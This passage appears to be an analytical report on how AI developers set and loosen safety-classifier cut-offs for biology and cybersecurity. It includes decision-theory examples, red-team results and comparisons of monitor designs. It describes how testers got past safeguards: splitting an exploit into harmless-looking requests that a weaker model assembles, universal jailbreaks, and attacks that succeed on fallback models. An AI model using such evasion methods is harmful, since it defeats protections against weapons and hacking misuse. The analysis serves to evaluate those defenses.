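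Written attack plans are just as hard to interpret. Experts who used Mythos 5 to write attack scenarios rated their own work largely feasible. But when five three-person teams wrote plans with the model's help, stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic can't build the designs to find out whether they work.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Experts average 22% on a set of virology questions with images, and the four recent models that Anthropic compared all scored more than twice that. The test can no longer show when a new model passes the expert level. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes a similar admission, though not about biology, from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because its "most concrete task-based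 evaluations" no longer register improvements.

Trials with human participants stay informative for longer, but they are slow and need scarce experts. Anthropic later judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the novel-weapons threshold too. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out how much that finding depends on such trials.

A low score can also mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, a task researchers call *elicitation*. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5 did better on almost every measure when Anthropic gave it more time and eight graded attempts by an earlier model. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists a lapse from 2024, when some of its evaluations left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought this was unlikely to have hidden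 much ability. Attackers have more time than testers to find good techniques, and Anthropic expects better prompts and software to fix some of the faults its testers saw in Mythos 5.

Other evidence suggests that tests overstate the danger. Anthropic gives less weight to high scores because models tend to do worse on real work than on well-defined tasks, and because users still need a lot of scientific skill to get good science out of them. The dispute over how much tacit laboratory knowledge matters is also unresolved. The true *H* could therefore be well above or well below a developer's best guess.

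### Why a small chance of extreme harm dominates

A cut-off chosen before anyone knows the true *H* misses the same share of harmful requests whatever *H* turns out to be. The expected loss is therefore the same as if *H* were known to equal its probability-weighted average.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that *H* is $2 million, the original figure, and a 10% chance that it is 100 times higher. The average is then $21.8 million, about 11 times higher, and $20 million of it comes from the unlikely case. The best cut-off falls from 1.5 to 0.70, and the share of harmless requests blocked rises from 6.7% to 24%. Both results are about the same as if *H* were certain to be ten times higher. A developer that used only the most likely value of *H* would leave the cut-off at 1.5.

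Uncertainty about *H* justifies a stricter cut-off only if it raises the average. If *H* is equally likely to be $1 million or $3 million, the average is still $2 million and the cut-off doesn't change. But people who study rare disasters usually disagree by factors, not by fixed amounts. If *H* is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher than $2 million, the average rises to $10.1 million, and the developer should block 17% of harmless requests.

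The other quantities may also depend on how capable the model turns out to be. If the model would also attract three times as many attackers in the hundredfold case, the developer should block 36% of harmless requests instead of 24%. If it would instead be ten times as valuable to harmless users in that case, the developer should block 18%.

Anthropic's overall risk estimates for novel weapons range from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, according to the August figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company put the chance that a given threat actor tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Those figures give the overall range if there are ten threat actors.

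The midpoint of that range on a log scale is one in 1,000. If every factor of ten within the range is equally likely, the average is about one in 300, roughly three times the midpoint. These figures describe the total risk, not *H*, but an error of that size in *H* would move the cut-off by 0.4.

Mowshowitz objects that the top of the range isn't a safe upper limit, because the three-step model behind it could be wrong. If there were a 5% chance that the model was wrong and that the true risk was one in five per decade, the average risk would be about one in 75, four times the earlier figure.

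### Four decision rules

A developer can decide under uncertainty by weighing outcomes by their probabilities, but some decision rules don't use probabilities. *Minimax* means choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice the developer could have made had it known the truth. Under the strong form of the *precautionary principle*, people shouldn't do something potentially catastrophic until somebody has shown it to be safe.

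The table applies the four rules to the example with a one-in-ten chance of hundredfold harm. Losses are in billions of dollars per billion requests.

| Rule | Score cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Loss if harm is as first assumed | Loss if harm is 100 times higher | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the most likely value | 1.50 | 6.7% | 0.27 | 13.5 | 1.59 |
| Expected cost | 0.70 | 24% | 0.50 | 2.65 | 0.72 |
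| Minimax regret | 0.43 | 33% | 0.68 | 1.68 | 0.78 |
| Minimax | −0.04 | 51% | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Strong precaution (block everything) | – | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The expected-cost rule gives the lowest average loss by construction, but only if the chance of hundredfold harm really is one in ten, and nobody can measure that chance. If it were one in 100, the developer should block 10% of harmless requests instead of 24%. The rule is also still open to the earlier objection that a disaster too unlikely to test for can largely determine the cut-off.

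Minimax needs no estimate of probability, but its main weakness is that it ignores probability. It would block 51% of harmless requests even if the chance of hundredfold harm were one in a million. It also depends entirely on which worst case the developer considers. Adding a thousandfold case, however unlikely, raises the share blocked to 79%.

Minimax regret is less extreme, but adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose the developer can choose only 0.43 or −0.04. The largest regret is $0.41 billion for 0.43 and $0.35 billion for −0.04, so the rule picks −0.04. Now add 1.5 as a third option. Its regret could exceed $12 billion, so the rule rejects it. But 1.5 would be the best choice if harm is as first assumed, so adding it raises the largest regret for −0.04 to $0.76 billion, and the rule now picks 0.43.

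Strong precaution does worse here than minimax even if the model is dangerous, because it blocks every harmless request to stop the last few harmful ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that precautions carry risks too. Blocking vaccine research or security repairs could also contribute to a catastrophe, so a developer that applied the principle consistently could neither block those requests nor answer them. The milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That rules out waiting for proof before adding a classifier, but it doesn't say where to put the cut-off.

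All four rules give a stricter cut-off than the most likely value does. The minimax-regret cut-off raises the average loss by only about 9% compared with the expected-cost cut-off, and it becomes the better of the two if the chance of hundredfold harm is above about 15%. A developer that suspects its one-in-ten estimate is too low could reasonably choose a cut-off between them.

### When waiting is worth it

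These rules treat the decision as final, but a developer can change its cut-off when it learns more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Preserving the area keeps both choices open, because development can't be undone. If better information is coming, this gives preservation an extra benefit, which they called *quasi-option value*, even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

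The same reasoning applies to opening a dangerous subject to all users. A blocked scientist can ask again in two months, but a developer can't take back a protocol that an attacker has saved.

Suppose that answering biology questions is worth $100 million to harmless users every two months, and that the model will be on sale for a year. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that its answers would leak information that causes $5.5 billion of harm. Allowing biology questions immediately has an expected value of $600 million minus $550 million, or $50 million, which is better than never allowing them. But if a two-month test will reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer can wait and allow the questions only if the model is safe. The expected value of waiting is 90% of $500 million, or $450 million.

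Waiting for the test result is better than opening the subject immediately as long as the result arrives within about eleven months. The test must also be able to clear safe models. If it clears no dangerous models but only half of safe ones, waiting is still worth $225 million. If it clears fewer than about one safe model in nine, the developer should open the subject immediately. A test on which every new model scores at expert level can't clear any of them, so it isn't worth waiting for.

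A temporary block can lower *B* in the cut-off calculation because harmless users still get their answers later. If a delayed answer keeps half its value, *B* is halved, and in the example with a one-in-ten chance of hundredfold harm, the developer should temporarily block 32% of harmless requests instead of 24%. But some answers lose all their value when delayed. For example, an attacker may exploit an unrepaired security flaw within days. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies while researchers wait.

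Waiting for more evidence becomes an excuse for permanent strictness when no more evidence is coming, or when no result would persuade the developer to loosen the threshold. This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith. If it releases a stronger model every few months and each one raises the same doubt, every decision to wait may be reasonable, yet users never get the access they were waiting for. A developer can guard against this by stating in advance which test it is waiting for, what result would lead it to loosen the threshold, and the date by which it will decide even if the test is inconclusive.

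### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic decided to use stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 before it had tested the finished model. It had found that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but Sonnet had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons. According to its report on the decision, Anthropic then decided to protect its next leading model even if it hadn't established a need. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice running them.

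Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had crossed the capability threshold, and noted that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold.

Anthropic called its stronger protections for Opus 4 precautionary, and its announcement says company policy allows a higher standard even when Anthropic isn't sure a model needs it. But the announcement also says the policy requires stronger protections for any model that Anthropic hasn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. By that wording, the doubt about Opus 4 was enough to make the protections compulsory.

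The decision is easy to defend on cost because the classifiers were narrow. At first they covered only biological weapons, and they targeted long projects rather than single facts such as the formula for sarin. Suppose they raised refusals for harmless users by 0.38 percentage points, as Anthropic's second research system did. At the example's $2 per false positive, that would cost $7.6 million per billion requests, excluding computing costs. Suppose also that the classifiers stopped 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and that *H* was $2 million if the model was dangerous and zero if it wasn't. They would then be worth running if there was at least a one-in-240 chance that the model was dangerous.

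Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 is less convincing as an example of waiting for evidence. In 2025 the company said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove the protections if it proved to be below the threshold. By June 2026 Anthropic had shifted the burden of proof, writing that it would class Mythos 5 as past the known-weapons threshold by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". It also skipped the two-day planning trial for its most capable models, which removed one possible source of such evidence. Keeping the protections was probably right, because later models were more capable. But that is a reason for lasting strictness, and the developer should defend it as such instead of calling it temporary.

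The protections also had a gap that no cut-off could have fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that didn't come from its own teams or deliberate red-teaming, finding no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely, and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. A developer should therefore allow for uncertainty about its safeguards as well as its model.

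### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August 2026 Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping people make or use chemical or biological weapons, according to a Benzinga article that Webull reposted. Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

Acting as though a model has crossed a threshold works well for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to run a narrow classifier. The developer doesn't have to determine whether the model has actually crossed it, which its tests can't show, and being wrong does little harm. This approach works less well for choosing a cut-off, because it treats a possibility as a certainty. In the example with a one-in-ten chance of hundredfold harm, the developer would block 51% of harmless requests, the same as under minimax, whereas minimizing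 expected cost would mean blocking 24%. The difference shrinks as the danger becomes more likely. With an even chance of hundredfold harm, minimizing expected cost would mean blocking 42%, so acting as though the worst were true is then a reasonable shortcut.

Anthropic handled the novel-weapons threshold differently, revising its definition on May 26, 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about. But according to the June system card, Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, so it might well have crossed the old threshold.

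Mowshowitz argues that developers should honor their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, since a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He also expects companies to take precautions when a model is obviously risky but technically below a threshold. Fable 5's near-total block on biology was such a precaution, and Anthropic attributes it to concern about dual-use abilities.

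The block mattered more to users and attackers than the label did. It was close to a strongly precautionary policy for biology. When Anthropic loosened the block two months later, it had a better classifier but still had doubts about Mythos 5's abilities. Waiting can therefore be useful even when the evidence about capability stays unclear.

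## How has Anthropic moved its cut-offs since 2025?

Anthropic's classifiers blocked little in 2025, blocked a great deal when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, and have blocked less with each main update since then. Outsiders can't see the cut-off scores behind these changes, but they can usually tell what kind of change Anthropic made from its descriptions of the classifiers' scope.

| Date | Model | What changed | Kind of change |
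|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Classifiers block a narrow set of requests about biological weapons | New classifier, narrow scope |
| Before June 2026 | Opus models after 4.6 | Classifiers start to block hacking requests | New classifier |
| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 | Larger safety margin in cybersecurity; most biology and chemistry goes to a weaker model; under 5% of sessions affected | Wider scope, and probably a lower cut-off |
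| July 1, 2026 | Fable 5 | Classifier stops a reported bypass but flags more harmless coding requests | Retraining |
| August 7, 2026 | Fable 5 | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% | Narrower scope and retraining |
| September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Narrower scope and retraining |
| November 9, 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests | Unclear |

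These percentages don't form a single trend. The last two measure different things, since one is a fall in cybersecurity interventions per session in a programming tool and the other is a fall in blocked requests in early tests. The falls of 60% and 55% therefore can't be compounded to conclude that 18% of the original blocks remain.

### From narrow blocks to a broad one

The classifiers on Opus 4 targeted long weapons projects and did not cover most of biology. Anthropic began blocking hacking requests later. It notes that Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked them, but later Opus models did. Adding a classifier for a new subject changes the scope of the safeguards.

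Fable 5 was the first publicly available model in Anthropic's most capable class, Mythos. Its cybersecurity classifiers covered writing exploits and the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain" a narrow block was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research. It therefore sent most requests in both subjects to Opus 4.8. A third set of classifiers screened for *distillation*, which is collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

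Anthropic said it launched this way because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months, and that reason looks sound. The company doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, and it still needed another 59 days to release a narrower biology classifier. During those days, biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got roughly the service they would have had if the launch had been delayed, apart from the interruptions. Everybody else got the stronger model sooner, except for nearly three weeks in June when a US order led Anthropic to suspend it. This argument supports launching with strict classifiers but not keeping them that strict indefinitely.

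### Where the safety margin falls

In July 2026 Anthropic published the list of cybersecurity activities that its classifiers sort into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers aimed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, tampering with logs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security tests of industrial controls, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block for general users |
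| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. High-risk activities are part of a security professional's normal work. Whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing them and with whose permission, which can't be determined from the text a classifier sees. Anthropic expects to block these activities until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

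The safety margin mainly covers the third category and extends into the fourth. Anthropic isn't very concerned about low-risk activities, but it blocks many of them because the classifier can't separate them cleanly from high-risk ones, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Some of the categories also overlap in practice. For example, a user studying malware, which is benign, and a user debugging it, which is prohibited, may both paste in the same malicious program and ask how it works.

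Anthropic's second reason for the margin is that it weakens jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks make a request look only somewhat more innocent. Under a strict cut-off, such a jailbreak may get an answer to a borderline request but not to a dangerous one. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor, and put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in that category.

In the worked example, suppose a jailbreak lowers the score of every harmful request by 1.5. At a cut-off of 1.5, the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 6.7% to 50%. At a cut-off of 0.5, it rises from 0.6% to 16%, but the lower cut-off also blocks 31% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%. A developer that expects frequent jailbreaks should still set a lower cut-off than it would choose based on ordinary harmful requests alone.

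### Three rounds of loosening

When Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's scope for the August update, it wrote detailed exemptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology became much less likely to trigger the classifier, which continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. So most of what Anthropic stopped blocking in August was material it had never considered dangerous and had blocked only because its first classifier was crude.

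When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic again told users to expect 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios. This probably referred to the same improvement as in August, because Anthropic kept the biology safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5, according to the Fable 5.1 system card.

The new loosening in September was in cybersecurity. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a software vendor's blog post, puts the reduction at about 60% per Claude Code session. Part of the reduction came from a change of scope. Fable 5.1 may now look for flaws in source code (the readable text programmers write), but still not in compiled binaries (the machine-readable files companies ship to customers). Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while people searching a binary are more often attackers.

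The new rule is easier to apply than the old one, which depended on what other models could find, because a classifier can easily distinguish source code from a binary. But the distinction is weak evidence of intent when the software is open source, because attackers can read that code too. The rule also blocks companies that want to check software they have bought.

It is not known how much of the 60% came from this change. If half of the earlier interventions had been for finding flaws in source code, the rest would have needed to fall by only a fifth to reach 60%. The classifier also seems to have improved, because Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive coding than Fable 5 when Anthropic ran both on samples of real traffic. An AI grader decided which sessions were purely defensive.

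The new scope also makes miss rates from before and after September hard to compare. In June, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier to stop a technique that got the model to point out software flaws. By September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code and write inputs that demonstrate them.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes Fable's safeguards in both subjects as strong. The 55% fall in blocked requests could come from a higher cut-off, a narrower scope or a better classifier.

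### Which model answers instead

The choice of fallback model matters as much as the cut-off, because it determines what help an attacker still gets after a request is blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests redirected to it from Fable 5. Since August, blocked biology requests have gone to the newer Opus 5, while blocked hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces.

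The classifiers limit what an attacker can do with Fable 5.1 without a jailbreak. They fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help than Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. But that conclusion can't cover finding flaws in source code, because Fable 5.1 now answers those requests itself.

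A better fallback model makes blocks less annoying, but it also gives diverted attackers more help, which is easy to overlook in the cut-off formula. In the earlier fallback example, the weaker model's help to an attacker accounted for $200,000 of the $2 million in harm, *B* was $0.20, and the total loss was $267 million per billion requests. Suppose a better fallback halves both *B* and *H*, to $0.10 and $900,000. The best cut-off stays at 0.77, but every diverted attacker now gets $1.1 million worth of help, and the total loss rises to about $1.13 billion. An upgrade that halved *B* would be worth making only if it gave each attacker less than about $25,000 in extra help.

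This calculation assumes that attackers can't get the better fallback model in another way. Anyone can use Opus 5 directly, so sending attackers there from Fable 5 gives them little they didn't already have. That makes Opus 5 a sensible fallback for biology. In cybersecurity, however, Opus 5's safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5.1's, so a programmer whose harmless request goes to Opus 4.8 might get a better answer by asking Opus 5 directly.

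Diverting requests measurably lowers a model's scores even outside security work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity classifiers intervened in tasks unrelated to security.

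### Does the record fit the theory?

Under the weighing rule, strictness should jump when a model suddenly becomes much more dangerous than the alternatives, then ease as classifiers improve. Anthropic's cut-offs have roughly followed this pattern. Its overall capability index shows a one-time jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed by progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic made that jump in capability available to the public with Fable 5, under the strictest safeguards, and loosened them during the slower progress that followed.

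The details fit better still, because the safeguards have followed specific dangerous skills more than general ability. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives results for the models without their safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability index | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |
| Attempts that found a flaw in open-source software | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
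| Attempts that went on to seize control of the program | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 52.4% | 98.0% |

In the last test, the model gets known crashes in an old version of Firefox's code, with some of the browser's defenses removed, and must turn one into a working attack. On the overall index, the differences between the three models are well within the margin of error, but Opus 5 got looser safeguards than either Fable model. Opus 5 is about as good as the Fable models at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them, so it makes sense that Anthropic allowed flaw-finding on Fable 5.1 and kept exploit-writing blocked. Stopping Fable 5.1 from finding flaws prevents little harm if Opus 5 can already find nearly the same ones.

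That last step is somewhat circular, since Opus 5 was an available alternative partly because Anthropic had already decided to let it find flaws in source code. A company can loosen its safeguards by citing its own models, just as rival companies can by citing one another's. This is less worrying here because outside models could find some flaws too. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the case that led to the June retraining. But those flaws were fairly easy to find, and the September rule also covers hard ones.

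Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its increased hacking abilities. This seems to mean wider than the margin for Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often. Interventions could still fall by 60% from Fable 5 because the safeguards cover a narrower range of activities. So Anthropic responded to greater capability with greater strictness, but only for the activities it still considered dangerous.

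Anthropic moved its cut-offs and scopes several times without a model crossing a new capability threshold. Its compliance framework has two tiers for hacking ability, and it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower one, for models that help with known techniques but still need people to run a large operation. It added the blocking classifiers anyway because the model was getting closer to the higher tier. Its biology assessment was also much the same in September as in June.

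Part of the record fits the theory less clearly. Mythos 5.1 is better than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so missing a harmful request of that kind should do at least as much harm as before. A looser cut-off would then need some other justification, such as a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, or more harm to legitimate users from false positives. If the classifier improved enough, Anthropic could have reduced false positives without missing more attacks. Otherwise, it accepted more risk to make the product less frustrating. Attack tests give some evidence on which of these happened.

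### What testers found

Before Fable 5's launch, an outside bug bounty (a program that pays people to find weaknesses) produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic. Specialist firms failed to find one that worked on long agent tasks, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defenses, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

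If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about one every 330 hours. Ten people working full time would work that many hours in less than a week. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that its monitoring can catch attackers before they use one at scale, but it doesn't expect to prevent them all.

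The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards before and after the June retraining. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures from their tests.

The September tests are more useful for judging whether loosening weakened the safeguards. In one, an AI attacker gets 400 calls to trick the protected model into completing a task such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data. When the classifiers block an attempt, the attacker can rewind the conversation and try something else. Anthropic ran this test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The classifiers also caught essentially all of a separate set of harmful examples.

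These results make it unlikely that Anthropic simply raised the cut-off a long way. They don't rule out a smaller rise, because ransomware and data theft are blatant examples, and a higher cut-off lets borderline requests through first. A classifier could still catch everything in a test set of blatant examples after borderline attacks had become easier.

Three outside firms attacked Fable 5.1 as well:

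- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be turned into a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask for harmful information on 100 topics and dual-use information on another 100. It obtained useful answers on none of the harmful topics and two of the dual-use ones.
- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it did get four with the help of a second, weaker model.

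The four successes from Trajectory Labs show that cut-offs in general can miss an attack split into small requests that look defensive or educational, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. The testers never showed Fable 5.1 the whole objective, and when they stated an objective, the classifiers blocked the request. In three of the four cases, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless-looking answers. In the fourth, it wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

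No reasonable cut-off on single requests would have stopped this, because Anthropic's rules allow each request. Only a system that connects requests across conversations could recognize the project, and it would still miss work done on another company's model. Anthropic plays down the result, saying that the attacks took a lot of manual work and that it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Testers could check this claim about marginal uplift by giving another team the same tasks and only a weaker model.

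The fallback model is another weak point. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the model that the safeguards had switched to. If so, a stricter cut-off would send more attackers to the fallback without stopping the attacks that succeed there. To stop those, Anthropic would have to strengthen the fallback's safeguards.

### What Anthropic hasn't disclosed

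In its launch announcement and its three later posts about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic doesn't say how often the classifiers miss harmful requests in real traffic, how common such requests are, or how much harm a miss or a false positive would do. The company keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to find new attacks and reduce false positives, and this data could help answer the first two questions.

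Without a miss rate, readers can't tell whether biology fallbacks fell 85% because Anthropic raised the cut-off or because the classifier improved. Suppose the June classifier diverted 90% of harmless biology questions. After an 85% fall, the August one would divert 13.5%. In the bell-curve example, with a separation of 3, Anthropic could get this result just by raising the cut-off from about −1.3 to 1.1. The share of harmful requests missed would then rise from about one in 100,000 to nearly 3%. Keeping the miss rate unchanged would require the separation to increase from 3 to about 5.4. Users would notice no difference between the two cases, but about 3,000 times as many harmful requests would get through in the first.

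The truth is probably in between. Much of the June block covered subjects that a classifier can easily tell apart from weapons work, such as the giraffe question in the earlier exam test, so allowing them again should add few misses. But Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, which could mean that it misses one harmful request in 20 or one in 10,000, and for a catastrophic risk that difference matters more than the 85%.

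Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details private, since attackers who knew the cut-off score or saw the hardest test examples could use them to refine their prompts. Attackers would learn much less from a miss rate measured on the same private set of borderline requests before and after each update. Publishing that rate would let readers tell whether the classifier had improved or the company had accepted more risk.

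## What have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Moonshot done?

OpenAI has published how often its safety classifiers miss harmful content in its own tests, and the rule it used to set one of its cut-offs. Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to capability levels. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, releases its models' weights, so it can't enforce a cut-off on people who download them.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

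In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on its stronger biology safeguards, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4 two months earlier.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast topic classifier flags messages about biology, and a slower reasoning model then sorts them into weapons work, high-risk dual-use work such as practical help with modifying a virus, or general science. The monitor checks users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers.

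OpenAI set the first cut-off so that the topic classifier would catch at least 95% of biology content. A classifier's *recall* is the share of target content that it catches, and its *precision* is the share of the content it flags that is target content.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biology content, in difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

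The reasoning model probably does better on ordinary traffic than the second row shows, because its test set included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version and borderline cases that biologists had labeled by hand.

The precision figures are harder to interpret because precision depends on what share of the test set is dangerous. If a quarter of the examples were dangerous, the reasoning model wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones. If half were, it wrongly flagged about 46%. In real traffic, where dangerous requests are rarer, precision could be far below 64.7%. OpenAI said it had favored recall and that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

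### Why the first cut-off can be loose

Suppose a million messages include 50,000 about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. The topic classifier flags dangerous biology messages as often as harmless ones. The reasoning model catches 83.8% of the dangerous messages it reads, wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless biology messages, and allows everything else. The first row below uses OpenAI's published figures for the topic classifier, and the second uses an invented, looser setting with 99% recall and 40% precision.

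| First stage | Messages the reasoning model reads | Dangerous messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published setting | 65,000 | 80 | 480 |
| Looser setting | 124,000 | 83 | 490 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 84 | 500 |

Loosening the first stage's cut-off nearly doubles the reasoning model's work but barely affects harmless users, because most of the extra messages aren't about biology and the second stage lets them through. The first cut-off therefore mainly determines how much computing the developer uses. The second cut-off matters most when a model becomes more capable, because it determines how many harmless requests the developer blocks for each dangerous one it stops.

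Anthropic's two-stage system works similarly, but its first stage looks for signs of danger instead of a topic. What counts as biology doesn't change when models improve, so OpenAI's first stage should need less adjustment. Its weakness is that a biology question an attacker disguises as something else may never reach the reasoning model.

### Stricter safeguards for hacking

OpenAI later used the same design for cybersecurity. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said the model's greater hacking ability had led the company to widen the scope of what it blocks for unvetted users to include large-scale automated searches for software flaws and attacks that chain several exploits together.

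OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that the new cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models. Better detection alone is unlikely to explain this. If the earlier safeguards caught even a fifth of the activity they targeted, catching all of it would be only a fivefold increase. The rest of the increase would have to come from a wider scope, a lower threshold or more attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that harmless users would notice the difference, and it let them retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

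With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also introduced classifiers that read the model's internal activity, like Anthropic's linear probes. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. A false alarm at this stage only delays the answer briefly.

On difficult test examples, OpenAI's whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. OpenAI published these results without precision figures, so they don't show how many harmless requests the system also blocked.

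The breakdown also shows that a second check can add little. In cybersecurity, checking prompts caught 74.9% of the examples, checking answers caught 79.8%, and doing both caught 80.6%. If the two checks' errors had been independent, together they would have caught about 95%, but the prompt check missed nearly everything the answer check missed. Adding the prompt check helped more in biology, where it raised the share caught from 89.7% with the answer check alone to 94.8%.

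This overlap matters because OpenAI's defense against hacking partly relies on attacks taking many steps. OpenAI argues that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so a jailbreak that works for only one task is less worrying. A universal jailbreak makes that protection much weaker because it gets past every check. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, though its testers could read the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

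### GPT-6 Astra

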